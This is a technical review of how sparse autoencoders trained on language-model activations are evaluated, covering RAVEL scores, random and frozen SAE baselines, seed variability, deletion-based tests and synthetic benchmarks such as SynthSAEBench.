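They trained these SAEs and ordinary ones on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. Each SAE had 73,728 latents and was trained on the same 500 million tokens of web text in the same order. They then ran SAEBench's version of RAVEL, which trains a new mask for each SAE and attribute.

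Ordinary BatchTopK SAEs, which keep the largest activations across a batch of tokens, scored 0.72 to 0.74 at an L0 of 160 or more. SAEs with a frozen decoder scored 0.57 to 0.62, and those with a frozen encoder scored 0.63 at an L0 of 160. SAEs with a soft-frozen decoder scored at least as high as ordinary ones and reached 0.78 at an L0 of 320.

Those figures come from single training runs. Korznikov and colleagues also trained three seeds of each design at an L0 of 160, and did the same for JumpReLU SAEs, in which each latent has its own learned threshold. The table gives means and standard deviations. An explained variance of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 means reconstruction no better than always outputting the average activation.

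| Design | Explained variance (BatchTopK) | RAVEL (BatchTopK) | RAVEL (JumpReLU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.85 | 0.720 ± 0.049 | 0.722 ± 0.046 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.728 ± 0.038 | 0.739 ± 0.038 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.641 ± 0.027 | 0.623 ± 0.024 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.554 ± 0.028 | 0.551 ± 0.030 |

They conclude that the RAVEL score cannot distinguish learned representations from random directions, but the results for the fully frozen designs don't support this. Those designs score 0.08 to 0.17 below ordinary SAEs, and the differences are statistically significant even with three seeds. The frozen decoder's score is close to the floor of 0.5, and may be at the floor if SAEBench includes pairs with matching values.

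The frozen-encoder result is harder to dismiss, because its score exceeds 0.5 by more than half as much as the ordinary SAE's does. But a frozen-encoder SAE is only partly random, since training still chooses all of its decoder directions.

Some of the gap may also come from reconstruction error rather than from how well the SAEs separate attributes. SAEBench doesn't add this error back to the SAE's output, so an SAE that explains about half of the variance probably loses many facts even without the mask. Running the frozen SAEs with the error term added back would show how much of the gap remains.

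#### How far a soft-frozen direction can move

The claim that random SAEs match trained ones therefore depends on the soft-frozen design. A cosine similarity of 0.8 allows a direction to turn by up to 37 degrees, which is a loose limit in a space with 2,304 dimensions.

Two random directions in such a space are almost perpendicular, with a typical cosine similarity of about 1/√2304, or 0.02. Let w₀ be a latent's starting direction and t the direction the model uses for "Japan", and suppose that the two are exactly perpendicular. Training can then move the latent to

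w = 0.8w₀ + 0.6t

This satisfies the limit, because the cosine similarity of w with w₀ is 0.8. But w's cosine similarity with "Japan" is now 0.6, about 29 times the typical value for a random direction.

A group of such latents can align with "Japan" more closely than one can. If ten of them turn towards "Japan" and all change by one unit, their shared parts add up to 6. Their random parts largely cancel because they point in unrelated directions, so they add up to only about 0.8 × √10, or 2.5. The combined change has a cosine similarity of 0.92 with "Japan".

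Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of an arbitrary feature lying within 37 degrees of any starting direction is below 10⁻³¹⁵. They infer that a soft-frozen SAE succeeds by combining nearly random directions. The calculation rules out latents that closely match a feature, but an intervention can change the answer without such a match, because it only has to move the activation far enough towards "Japan".

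Their own test of tighter limits suggests that the permitted movement matters a great deal:

| Minimum cosine similarity with the start | Largest turn | Similarity it allows with a perpendicular target | RAVEL score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 37° | 0.60 | 0.728 |
| 0.90 | 26° | 0.44 | 0.712 |
| 0.95 | 18° | 0.31 | 0.681 |
| 1 (fully frozen) | 0° | 0 | 0.562 |

The score in the last row differs slightly from the one in the previous table because this frozen decoder has the same kind of random start as the other three rows. Letting the decoder directions turn by just 18 degrees closes about three quarters of the gap between a frozen decoder and an ordinary SAE. If random directions were good enough, the turn would have made little difference.

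The directions in ordinary SAEs don't move very far early in training either. In one JumpReLU SAE, most directions still had a cosine similarity of around 0.8 with their starting values after a tenth of the training. By then, explained variance had reached 0.82, compared with a final value of 0.86. Korznikov and colleagues take this as a sign that SAEs improve mainly through small adjustments to random directions. A soft-frozen SAE therefore resembles an ordinary one partway through training, so similar scores are not very surprising.

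The scores of soft-frozen and ordinary BatchTopK SAEs also may not be equal. The measured difference is 0.008, but with three seeds and standard deviations of 0.04 to 0.05, its 95 per cent margin of error is about 0.1.

In a separate test with planted features, Korznikov and colleagues looked for latents with a cosine similarity above 0.8 to a true feature. Almost all soft-frozen latents would fail that standard, yet they score about as well on RAVEL as ordinary latents. A high score is therefore not evidence that any latent closely matches a direction the model uses. A score of around 0.6 is weak evidence of anything, since an SAE with an untrained encoder can reach it. Korznikov and colleagues recommend training all three designs alongside any new SAE, with several seeds, which would give each score a more demanding baseline than doing nothing.

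#### Fully random SAEs and late layers

Chanin found that an SAE with random weights scored 0.291 on RAVEL, compared with 0.697 for a public Gemma Scope SAE with about the same L0. Shuffling the Gemma Scope SAE's decoder, so that each latent wrote another latent's direction, lowered its score to 0.290. The shuffling barely changed three other SAEBench scores, because they depend only on when latents activate. A high RAVEL score therefore requires at least that the encoder and decoder match.

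But this is an easy test to pass. A faithful reconstruction left unchanged would score about 0.5, so a score of 0.29 means decoding alone had destroyed many of the facts. Any SAE that reconstructs badly enough would fail in the same way, however well it separated the attributes.

Korznikov and colleagues repeated their comparison at layer 19 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 16 of Llama-3-8B, and reported that frozen SAEs remained competitive. At layer 19, ordinary SAEs scored 0.51 and the frozen designs scored 0.49 to 0.51. On Llama, ordinary SAEs scored 0.53 and the frozen designs scored 0.48 to 0.52.

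More likely, the test had stopped working at these layers. One of the frozen Llama SAEs scored 0.485 even though its explained variance was zero, which means its output carried essentially no information about which city the prompt mentioned. The model had presumably already passed the city's attributes on to later tokens, so the SAE's output at the city's token had little effect. Ties at these layers are therefore not evidence of what either kind of SAE learned.

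### How stable the score is

When Chanin ran the RAVEL test five times on a Gemma Scope SAE with about 65,000 latents, the results were:

| Score | Mean | Standard deviation | Variation as a share of the mean | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disentangle | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.2% | 0.004 |
| Cause | 0.676 | 0.019 | 2.8% | 0.075 |
| Isolation | 0.736 | 0.018 | 2.5% | 0.071 |

The last column applies when a researcher tests two SAEs once each. A larger difference than this would be unlikely (less than 5 per cent) if the SAEs were equally good. It is 3.93 times the standard deviation, where the multiplier allows for having only five runs from which to estimate the noise. (Chanin gives the figures for the first two scores, and the same formula gives the third.)

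Errors in cause and isolation largely offset each other, which is why their average varies so little. One can work out how closely they do so. If s_C, s_I and s_D are the standard deviations of the cause, isolation and disentangle scores, the correlation between cause and isolation is

r = (4s_D² − s_C² − s_I²) / (2s_C s_I)

The same calculation works for SAEs that differ in training seed. Vafaii, Rao and colleagues give the figures it requires for several sets of five such SAEs in *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow*.

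| What varied | SAE | s_C | s_I | s_D | Implied r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test seed | Gemma Scope, 65,000 latents | 0.019 | 0.018 | 0.001 | −0.99 or lower |
| Test seed | Gemma Scope, 16,000 latents | 0.008 | 0.011 | 0.003 | −0.85 |
| Training seed | BatchTopK, 16,000 latents | 0.018 | 0.021 | 0.009 | −0.58 |
| Training seed | BatchTopK, 524,000 latents | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.004 | −0.68 |

This is probably because the mask's size varies from run to run, which improves the cause score at the expense of the isolation score, or the reverse. So the disentangle score is a stable measure of how well the SAE allows both, but the latents the mask selects may differ between runs. Anyone who wants to name "the country latents" should train several masks and check how much they overlap.

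The threshold of 0.004 is also too lenient for comparing SAE designs, because it doesn't account for variation from retraining. Korznikov and colleagues found a standard deviation of about 0.05 between training seeds. It isn't clear why their SAEs varied so much more than the BatchTopK SAEs in the table.

Rankings of SAE designs don't fully replicate. Matryoshka SAEs led in SAEBench, but Vafaii and colleagues, who used a tenth of the training data and rescaled the activations, found BatchTopK slightly ahead at every size from 65,000 latents upwards. At one size, for example, BatchTopK scored 0.745 and Matryoshka 0.737.

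#### Telling similar SAEs apart

A stable score is of little use if it is the same for every SAE. Chanin tested whether scores differ between SAEs using two sets of them, measuring each SAE repeatedly during training. The first set had four clearly different SAEs (BatchTopK and Matryoshka, each at two levels of sparsity). The second had four variants of the Matryoshka design that differed in a single setting, with three training seeds each.

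For the first set, Chanin divided the spread between the SAEs' average scores by the typical fluctuation from one checkpoint to the next. A ratio of 1 means the differences between SAEs are no larger than the fluctuations. For the second set, he estimated how much of the variation in each score came from the choice of variant rather than the training seed or the checkpoint.

| Score | Ratio for four different SAEs | Variation due to the Matryoshka variant | Different winners across three seeds |
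|---|---|---|---|
| Disentangle | 2.6 | 25% | 2 |
| Cause | 1.0 | 2% | 3 |
| Isolation | 0.7 | 10% | 1 |

The disentangle score does fairly well by the standards of the field. It was one of seven measures out of 34 for which the choice of variant explained more than 20 per cent of the variation, a share that would occur by chance less than once in a thousand. But reconstruction error had a ratio of 14.2 on the first set. On the second set, the disentangle score's rankings with different training seeds had an average correlation of only 0.20, so the score can detect that similar SAEs differ but does not reliably identify the better one.

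Chanin recommends reporting the disentangle score by default and avoiding the separate cause and isolation scores. This is good advice for ranking similar SAEs, but diagnosing a single SAE still requires both separate scores. In Huang and colleagues' results, for example, the SAE's cause scores for language and country differed by 65 points, far more than noise would explain.

### Whether the score tracks quality

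A score could be stable and still measure the wrong thing. To check for this, Chanin used artificial activations built from 16,384 known directions. Because the true features are known, he could measure how well an SAE recovers them and test whether better SAEs score higher on a benchmark. He tested several other measures in SAEBench this way, but not RAVEL, which needs a language model to answer questions after the intervention. Artificial activations have no later layers to produce the answers.

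A researcher could get round this by adding a simple substitute for the later layers. They could plant directions for countries, continents and languages, and attach a fixed classifier that reads each attribute from its own directions. Comparing the classifier's outputs before and after a swap would give cause and isolation scores for SAEs of known quality. This would test the SAE and the mask together, although it wouldn't reproduce everything a language model does.

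The evidence so far is indirect. The disentangle score rose throughout training for every SAE in Chanin's first set, as a measure of quality should. Vafaii and colleagues tested BeFOND, a method that has no encoder and instead finds each activation's latents through repeated updates in which overlapping latents compete to explain the same evidence. BeFOND recovered planted features better than the SAEs they compared it with, and it also had the highest RAVEL scores, rising from 0.786 with 16,000 latents to 0.827 with 524,000. The best ordinary SAE trained on the same data scored 0.748 at the larger size, and a Gemma Scope SAE trained on 160 times as much data scored 0.756.

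We would expect this if RAVEL tracked quality, but the agreement comes mainly from one method. Other comparisons are evidence against this. Korznikov and colleagues found that on artificial activations, TopK SAEs recovered the planted features best and Matryoshka SAEs worst, yet Matryoshka SAEs scored highest on RAVEL in SAEBench. The constraint in *C²R* reduced two known defects of SAEs without raising their RAVEL score. Either RAVEL misses some real improvements, or an SAE's ability to recover artificial features is a poor guide to how well it works on a language model.

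The same artificial data give a reason to think that RAVEL overstates how well SAEs have learned attributes. Korznikov and colleagues planted 3,200 features in a 100-dimensional space, with some features active far more often than others, and gave each SAE 3,200 latents. All four SAE designs had an explained variance of about 0.71, but three recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the features, and TopK recovered 43 per cent. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most frequently active. RAVEL's filter keeps the cities about which the language model answers most accurately, and these are probably also the ones that appear most often in an SAE's training data. An SAE that scores well on cities such as Paris and Tokyo may therefore not do as well on rarer places or concepts.

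### What a group can do and what one latent means

The interventions in RAVEL copy a whole group of latents, so even a perfect score would apply only to the group as a whole. Suppose latent P pushes the activation one unit towards a new country and one unit towards a new language, while latent Q pushes it one unit towards the new country and one unit away from the new language. If both change by the same amount, the effects on language cancel and only the country changes. The pair isolates country perfectly, although neither latent does so alone. Someone who labelled P "country" and increased it would change the language too.

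The opposite error is also possible, because a group of latents can change the model's answer without including every latent that represents the attribute. If "France" has a strength of 10, spread equally over five latents, copying three of them from Tokyo leaves "France" at 4 and brings in "Japan" at 6. The model may well answer "Japan" while two latents still represent France. Karvonen and colleagues note that, in RAVEL generally, steering a few important latents can be enough to change an answer even when the concept is spread over many. They prefer to set latents to zero when testing whether a group contains everything the SAE represents about a concept.

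The score is not adjusted for the number of latents in the mask, although that number affects how the score should be interpreted. Hoang and colleagues are unusual in publishing mask sizes, and their masks for a city's country contained between 2,828 and 12,900 latents. Any one intervention changes far fewer. If 160 latents are active for each city, at most 320 can differ between two cities. The masks are large because different cities activate different latents. Even so, a person can't inspect thousands of latents, and a mask that large is far from having one latent for each concept.

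Korznikov and colleagues consider the defence that SAEs are meant to represent concepts through groups of latents. They reply that researchers usually label, steer and intervene on latents one at a time, so relying on groups would give up the main reason for using SAEs. This concern fits the geometry of the soft-frozen design, in which ten latents that each match "Japan" only loosely can together match it closely.

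Limiting the size of the mask would help researchers tell whether a high score depends on a few latents or many. They could report the best disentangle score with 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 latents for each attribute value. If ten latents for "Japan" did nearly as well as a thousand, researchers could examine and test each of the ten separately. If the score stayed near one half until the mask contained hundreds of latents, the SAE would still allow selective changes to a city's country, but labelling any one latent "Japan" would be unjustified.

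## Datasets that label concepts in other ways

RAVEL's scores are hard to interpret partly because real facts are correlated and nobody knows how the model represents them. Other datasets avoid some of these problems by labelling something other than facts about entities, but each has its own cost:

| Material | What the labels describe | What it gains | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences with two names | The names and their order | Attributes vary freely, and every combination occurs in a real prompt | The model reads the attributes from the prompt instead of recalling them |
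| Biographies and product reviews | Profession and gender, or product type and sentiment | Natural text, and a test of whether the chosen latents hold the whole concept | The test measures a classifier's answers, not the language model's |
| Sentences from a grammar | Voice, tense, sentiment and subject domain | Researchers choose how strongly the concepts correlate | The text is narrow, with only four concepts |
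| Synthetic activations | Every feature | The true features are known | There is no language model |

### Names that vary freely

MIB's task about repeated names uses sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should end with "Mary". *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2025) used this task to test SAEs on GPT-2 small. It labelled three attributes of each prompt: the indirect object (Mary), the subject (John, the repeated name) and the order in which the two names first appear. The names and their order can vary independently.

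This makes it possible to build a supervised dictionary from simple averages. For each value of an attribute, Makelov and colleagues took the average activation over prompts with that value and subtracted the average over all prompts:

u(Mary) = mean activation when the indirect object is Mary − mean activation over all prompts

The activation for any prompt is then roughly the overall mean plus three such vectors, one for each attribute. To change the indirect object from Mary to Mike, one subtracts u(Mary) and adds u(Mike).

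The averages isolate the indirect object because the other two attributes vary independently of it and cancel out. The other attributes of a city would not cancel out, since the average over Japanese cities also contains "Asia" and "Japanese". The averages are also less open to the objection the same three researchers raised against trained subspaces in 2023, because no step selects directions based on whether they produce the desired answer.

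Another advantage is that each edit can be compared with an activation from a real prompt. Anyone can write the same sentence with Mike in place of Mary, whereas no natural prompt shows what GPT-2's activation should be when Paris is in Japan. Makelov and colleagues recorded the activation on the Mike sentence and inserted it into the model's run on the Mary sentence. Edit accuracy is the share of edits after which the model predicts the same next word as it does with the recorded activation inserted.

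For SAEs, they limited each edit to a small number of latents, usually two, so that one could be removed and another added. They chose the latents in two ways. The more lenient method searched, for each edit, for the latents that brought the activation closest to the target. The stricter method required the latents to be good detectors of the names or order involved.

If an SAE had one latent for each combination of names and order, exchanging just two latents would change all three attributes. Makelov and colleagues therefore also measured how much of the SAE's reconstruction each edit removed, and compared it with the amount the supervised edit removed.

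The results depended heavily on the SAE's design and training text. Standard SAEs trained on sentences from the task reconstructed activations well enough for GPT-2 to keep solving the task, but their two-latent edits were much worse than the supervised ones. Gated SAEs, which separate the decision to activate a latent from how strongly it activates, did better. TopK SAEs did better still and were competitive with the supervised dictionary, especially in the lenient version. Standard SAEs trained on general web text were worse at both reconstruction and editing than those trained on the task.

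This is a much better result for SAEs than most of those on RAVEL, and it takes two latents instead of thousands. But the conditions were unusually favourable. The successful SAEs were trained only on sentences from the task, and the TopK SAEs had exactly three active latents for a task with three attributes. The plotted edits also changed only the indirect object and the order, not the subject.

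A smaller experiment suggests that SAEs trained on general text do worse at this. Makelov and colleagues gave a four-layer model trained on children's stories a text saying that a child loved an animal and a sport, followed by "really loved both". When they inserted the activation from a story with a different animal, the model ranked the new animal above the other animals 77.1 per cent of the time. The supervised edit did so 73 per cent of the time and left the sport mostly unchanged. TopK SAEs trained on the model's own training stories could not match the supervised edit, even with eight latents changed.

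#### Attributes that SAEs miss or split

The supervised dictionary also showed which attributes an SAE had failed to learn. One attention head, a component that moves information between tokens, used both the indirect object and the subject. Removing either attribute changed the model's preference between the names by about the same amount. At the best sparsity setting, SAEs had a reasonably good latent for 81 to 85 per cent of the indirect-object names but only 5 to 10 per cent of the subject names.

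The vectors for indirect objects were slightly longer than those for subjects. When Makelov and colleagues shortened the indirect object vectors, the SAEs found more of the subject names, so the stronger attribute had kept the SAEs from finding the weaker one. Similarly, if a model represents a city's country more strongly than its language, an SAE could lack good latents for language even though the model represents the two separately.

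The SAEs also split the order of the names, which has only two values, into ten or more latents with no clear meaning. Makelov and colleagues found that, in a toy model with two clusters of activations, a suitable SAE with many latents could achieve a lower loss than one with a single latent per cluster, so more data would not necessarily prevent the splitting.

The method is hard to extend to other tasks because someone has to find attributes that match the model's computation. For this task, earlier researchers had already worked out which attention heads were involved. The sentences also follow fixed templates, and the model only has to read the names from the prompt, so a good score is weak evidence about facts that the model recalls from training.

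### Deleting latents instead of swapping them

Two tests in SAEBench use natural text. They apply classifiers to the language model's activations, rather than asking it questions, and measure how the classifiers' accuracy changes when a few latents are set to zero. One dataset contains short biographies labelled by profession and gender, and the other contains Amazon reviews labelled by product category and sentiment.

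Spurious correlation removal (SCR) tests whether deleting latents for one concept can stop a classifier from relying on it. Karvonen and colleagues describe the following procedure:

1. Train a linear classifier to tell professors from nurses, using only male professors and female nurses. The classifier can use either profession or gender, and it learns to use both.
2. Train another classifier to recognise gender, and use it to rank the SAE's latents by how much they contribute to that prediction.
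3. Set the top n latents to zero.
4. Test the first classifier on a balanced set that includes female professors and male nurses.

The score is the share of the possible improvement that the deletion achieves:

SCR = (accuracy after deletion − accuracy before) / (accuracy of an unbiased classifier − accuracy before)

For example, if deleting the latents raises the biased classifier's accuracy from 70 to 80 per cent, and an unbiased classifier's accuracy is 95 per cent, the score is 10/25, or 0.4. Deleting latents that also carry information about profession lowers the score, so SCR tests isolation as well.

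Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) extends the idea to several classes. Karvonen and colleagues train a classifier for each of five professions, such as accountant and dentist, and delete the latents that matter most for one classifier. The score is the drop in that classifier's accuracy minus the average drop for the others. If deleting the accountant latents lowers the accountant classifier's accuracy by 20 percentage points and the others' by 3 on average, the score is 0.17.

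#### Why deletion is a stricter test

Karvonen and colleagues chose deletion because a swap can succeed even if it misses some of the concept's latents. In the earlier example with five "France" latents, copying Tokyo's values into three of them could produce "Japan" because "Japan" outweighed the remaining 4 units of "France". Deleting those three would leave the 4 units with nothing to outweigh them, so a classifier that relied on "France" could still use them.

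Karvonen and colleagues usually add the reconstruction error back in these tests, which makes them even stricter. Any information about gender that the SAE's latents don't capture remains in that error, so deleting latents can't remove it. A low score can therefore mean that the selection missed some gender latents, that gender is spread over more than n latents, or that the SAE didn't capture all the information about gender.

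SCR takes about 6 minutes per SAE and TPP about 2, compared with 45 for RAVEL, because neither SCR nor TPP runs the language model after each intervention. Their scores therefore can't show whether the model itself uses the deleted information.

#### Falling scores and a perfect dictionary

Chanin found serious problems with both scores. He used the same four SAEs as in his RAVEL tests, which he measured during training, and another 35 trained on synthetic activations. For those 35, he could measure how closely the latents' directions matched the true ones. The table gives results for different numbers of deleted latents. The first and third rows are for a BatchTopK SAE with an L0 of 50.

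| | 10 deleted | 100 deleted | 500 deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCR, change per billion training tokens | −0.065 | −0.083 | −0.038 |
| SCR, correlation with true quality | +0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |
| TPP, change per billion training tokens | +0.010 | −0.046 | −0.030 |
| TPP, correlation with true quality | −0.03 | +0.46 | +0.60 |

A useful score should rise as an SAE trains and be higher for better SAEs. Neither SCR nor TPP does both at any of these settings. When the test deleted ten latents, which Chanin treats as the standard setting, SCR fell during training for two of the four SAEs. TPP fell for all four whenever the test deleted 50 or more.

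A falling score could be correct, because training might spread gender over more latents, and deleting a fixed number of them would then remove less of it. Chanin's perfect dictionary is stronger evidence that the test is faulty. Its latents had exactly the true directions and were active exactly when the true features were, yet with ten deletions SCR ranked it below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs.

The fixed number of deletions may be the cause. In these synthetic tasks, the unwanted concept was either one true feature or a combination of two, so a perfect dictionary needs at most two latents for it. Deleting ten latents removes at least eight others, some of which may help the classifier with the concept it is supposed to keep. This could also explain why the correlation with quality becomes negative as the number of deletions grows. Choosing the number separately for each concept might help,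 although Chanin did not test this.

SCR gives some information about an SAE's quality. When Chanin shuffled the decoder of a Gemma Scope SAE, its SCR score fell from 0.208 to about zero. Its TPP score fell from 0.046 to 0.004, a drop of only about 1.5 times the original score's standard deviation between runs. SCR's correlation with true quality varied with the synthetic data. With ten deletions, the correlation was +0.90 when feature strengths varied more and −0.10 when features were active more often, though each figure comes from only five trained SAEs.

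Karvonen and colleagues had already found that TPP gave higher scores to SAEs trained on a version of Pythia-1B with random weights than to SAEs trained on the real model. They warn against reading much into this, because classifiers on the random model are less accurate to begin with. Chanin recommends avoiding both tests, which is sensible advice for ranking SAEs. The argument for deletion still holds, though, because the evidence is only against these two ways of turning deletion into a score.

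### Sentences with a chosen correlation

When any of these datasets shows that two concepts are entangled, the SAE may have merged them because they often appeared together in its training data. Mueller and colleagues tested this in *From Isolation to Entanglement* by controlling how often concepts appeared together. They used a grammar, a set of rules for building sentences, to generate 382,459 training sentences and 1,007 test sentences. Each sentence has four labels: voice (active or passive), tense (present or past), sentiment (positive, neutral or negative) and domain (news, science, fantasy or other). To make positive sentiment correlate with science, for instance, they included more sentences that had both.

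#### What the correlational measures found

They first checked how well the latents' activations tracked the labels, without changing the model. One measure, the mean correlation coefficient, is the average of each label's correlation with the latent that matches it best. Supervised classifiers scored much higher than SAEs on this measure until the correlation between concepts reached about 0.9. SSAEs, which are trained on the difference between the activations for two sentences, were the most robust of the SAEs. Their scores stayed about the same however strongly the concepts correlated.

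Other measures showed where the SAEs fell short:

- **Disentanglement** is high if each latent helps to predict only one concept.
- **Completeness** is high if only one latent helps to predict each concept.
- **Informativeness** is high if a classifier can recover the concepts from the latents at all.
- **Explicitness** is high if a simple classifier is enough.

All the SAE designs scored high on disentanglement, informativeness and explicitness, and low on completeness. A classifier generally stopped improving after about ten latents per concept. The model's own neurons scored lower on the first three measures. SAEs were therefore clearly better than neurons by correlational standards, unlike in MIB's causal comparison.

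#### What happened when they changed a latent

High disentanglement suggests that increasing one latent should change one concept. To test this, Mueller and colleagues increased the best latent for each concept and used classifiers on the model's final layer to measure what changed. They measured selectivity (the intended effect divided by the total side effects) and independence, which compares how much a concept's own latent affects it with the total effect of the other concepts' latents on it. The table gives the mean scores at a low and a high correlation between two concepts in the SAE's training data.

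| SAE | Correlation | Pythia-70M: independence | Pythia-70M: selectivity | Gemma-2-2B: independence | Gemma-2-2B: selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.1 | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| ReLU | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.23 | 0.29 |
| TopK | 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.84 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| TopK | 0.9 | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| SSAE | 0.1 | 0.42 | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| SSAE | 0.9 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.36 |

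The lowest selectivity, 0.25, means that the side effects added up to four times the intended effect. That total covers all the values of the other three concepts, which are seven to nine of the eleven values in the dataset. The average side effect on each value was about half as large as the intended effect, which is still far from selective. Some latents did much better than the average, with selectivity as high as 1.29.

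Raising the correlation from 0.1 to 0.9 increased mean selectivity in four of the six comparisons and reduced it in two. The side effects therefore don't seem to come mainly from concepts appearing together in the SAE's training data. They could still come from correlations in the language model's own training data, which Mueller and colleagues could not control.

They also increased two latents at once. The sum of the two separate effects predicted the combined effect almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.98 to 1.00, so the side effects come from individual latents rather than from interactions between them.

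Because effects add up, a group of latents could be selective if their side effects cancelled, as with latents P and Q in the earlier example. Mueller and colleagues did not look for such groups, so nobody knows how much using them would improve selectivity on this dataset.

The grammar allows control over correlations, but its text is less realistic and much less varied than what SAEs normally process. Its concepts also describe whole sentences instead of things mentioned in them. The results depend on how one picks the latent, too. Mueller and colleagues chose the one that correlated best with each concept, but they cite earlier evidence that the latents that detect a concept are rarely the ones that control it in the output. They also tried choosing latents by gradients.

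### Activations built from known features

Even with a grammar, the labels describe the text, and the language model may represent it in some other way. The only way to be certain of the true features is to create the activations oneself. Chanin's perfect dictionary came from such a dataset, which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, designed as a standard test for SAEs. Each synthetic activation is a weighted sum of the features that are present, plus a constant:

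a = c₁d₁ + c₂d₂ + … + b

Each d is the direction of a feature and each c is its strength, which is zero if the feature is absent. The dataset has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with 34 active at a time on average. Some features are much more common than others, and some tend to appear together.

Of these features, 10,880 form 128 trees. A feature can be active only if its parent is, and two features with the same parent are never active together. Countries and continents have the same structure, since a city in India is also in Asia and cannot be in Japan. Researchers can therefore study the conditions that lead to feature absorption while knowing exactly which features are present.

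Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend SAEs with 4,096 latents, because real SAEs probably also have fewer latents than the model has features. They score each SAE by pairing its latents with true features and measuring how closely their directions match. They also score how accurately each latent's activity indicates that its feature is present.

No SAE design came close to perfect on both measures. In Chanin's audit, the average match between directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79 for trained SAEs, where 1 is perfect. Matryoshka SAEs scored highest on both measures even though they reconstructed the activations poorly, which agrees with their results in SAEBench.

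That ranking depends partly on the design of the data, since Matryoshka SAEs came last on Korznikov and colleagues' synthetic activations. SynthSAEBench may favour them because it has a large built-in hierarchy, the kind of structure they are designed to capture. Whether the ranking applies to a language model depends on how hierarchical the model's own features are.

Matching Pursuit SAEs pick their active latents one at a time, each accounting for part of what the previous ones left over. On this dataset, they reconstructed the activations well but matched the true features poorly, so comparing designs only by reconstruction error would have been misleading. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that these SAEs improved reconstruction by using small accidental overlaps between directions.

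The paper describes the benchmark as a lower bound. The benchmark assumes that features are directions that add together, as SAEs were designed to assume, so an SAE design that fails on it is unlikely to work on a real model. A good result is less informative because the assumption may not hold in real models.

### Matching directions that never activate

Synthetic activations alone include no model output to test, but a very small network can provide both known features and an output. In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Bal (2026) trained a network to compress 32 features into 8 dimensions and then reconstruct them. The network represented 22 of the features well and dropped the other 10. Bal then trained TopK SAEs with 128 latents on the compressed activations and counted a feature as recovered if some latent's direction had an absolute cosine similarity of at least 0.90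 with the feature's direction.

The question was whether the matching latent did anything. Bal presented each feature alone 500 times, checked whether the latent became active, and measured how the network's output changed when the latent was set to zero. The table compares an SAE with good settings and one with deliberately poor ones:

| | Good SAE (4 active latents) | Poor SAE (13 active latents) |
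|---|---|---|
| Features recovered, out of 22 | 22 | 18 |
| Recovered features whose latent never activated | 2 (9%) | 3 (17%) |
| Median effect on the target feature, relative to other features | 134 | 68 |

Bal's abstract gives a much higher figure of up to 77 per cent for the poor SAE. That figure comes from an earlier run in which 17 of the 22 closest latents never activated, but only one of those 17 was similar enough to count as a match. The lower figures are the better estimate, but they are still rough because the number of features the poor SAE recovered changed greatly between the two runs.

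The two failures in the good SAE are more interesting than the rate because the matches were almost perfect, with cosine similarities above 0.999. In each case, the network had stored two features in opposite directions, which is an efficient way to store features that rarely appear together. The SAE learned one latent for the pair. Its latents can't have negative activations, so this one activated for the feature on the positive side and stayed at zero for the other. Because the matching rule ignored the sign, the latent was counted as a match for both features.

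Setting such a latent to zero did not affect the feature on the negative side, because the latent was already zero. But forcing the latent to a negative value changed that feature strongly and selectively. Bal describes these features as impossible to monitor but possible to steer through the same latent. However, the SAE never produces negative values, so the steering is not evidence that it represents the feature on ordinary inputs.

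Taking the sign into account would prevent this error. SynthSAEBench also ignores the sign when it matches directions, but the problem should be much rarer there because its features point in nearly perpendicular directions. The problem does not affect interchange interventions, because copying a latent that is zero for both cities earns no credit on the cause test.

Bal also tried the audit on a public SAE for GPT-2 small, using example prompts for 83 concepts in place of known features. Only seven concepts had a close enough match, and one of those seven latents never activated. Seven cases are far too few to estimate a rate. A handful of latents were the closest match for dozens of unrelated concepts, so being the closest match for a concept is poor evidence that a latent represents it.
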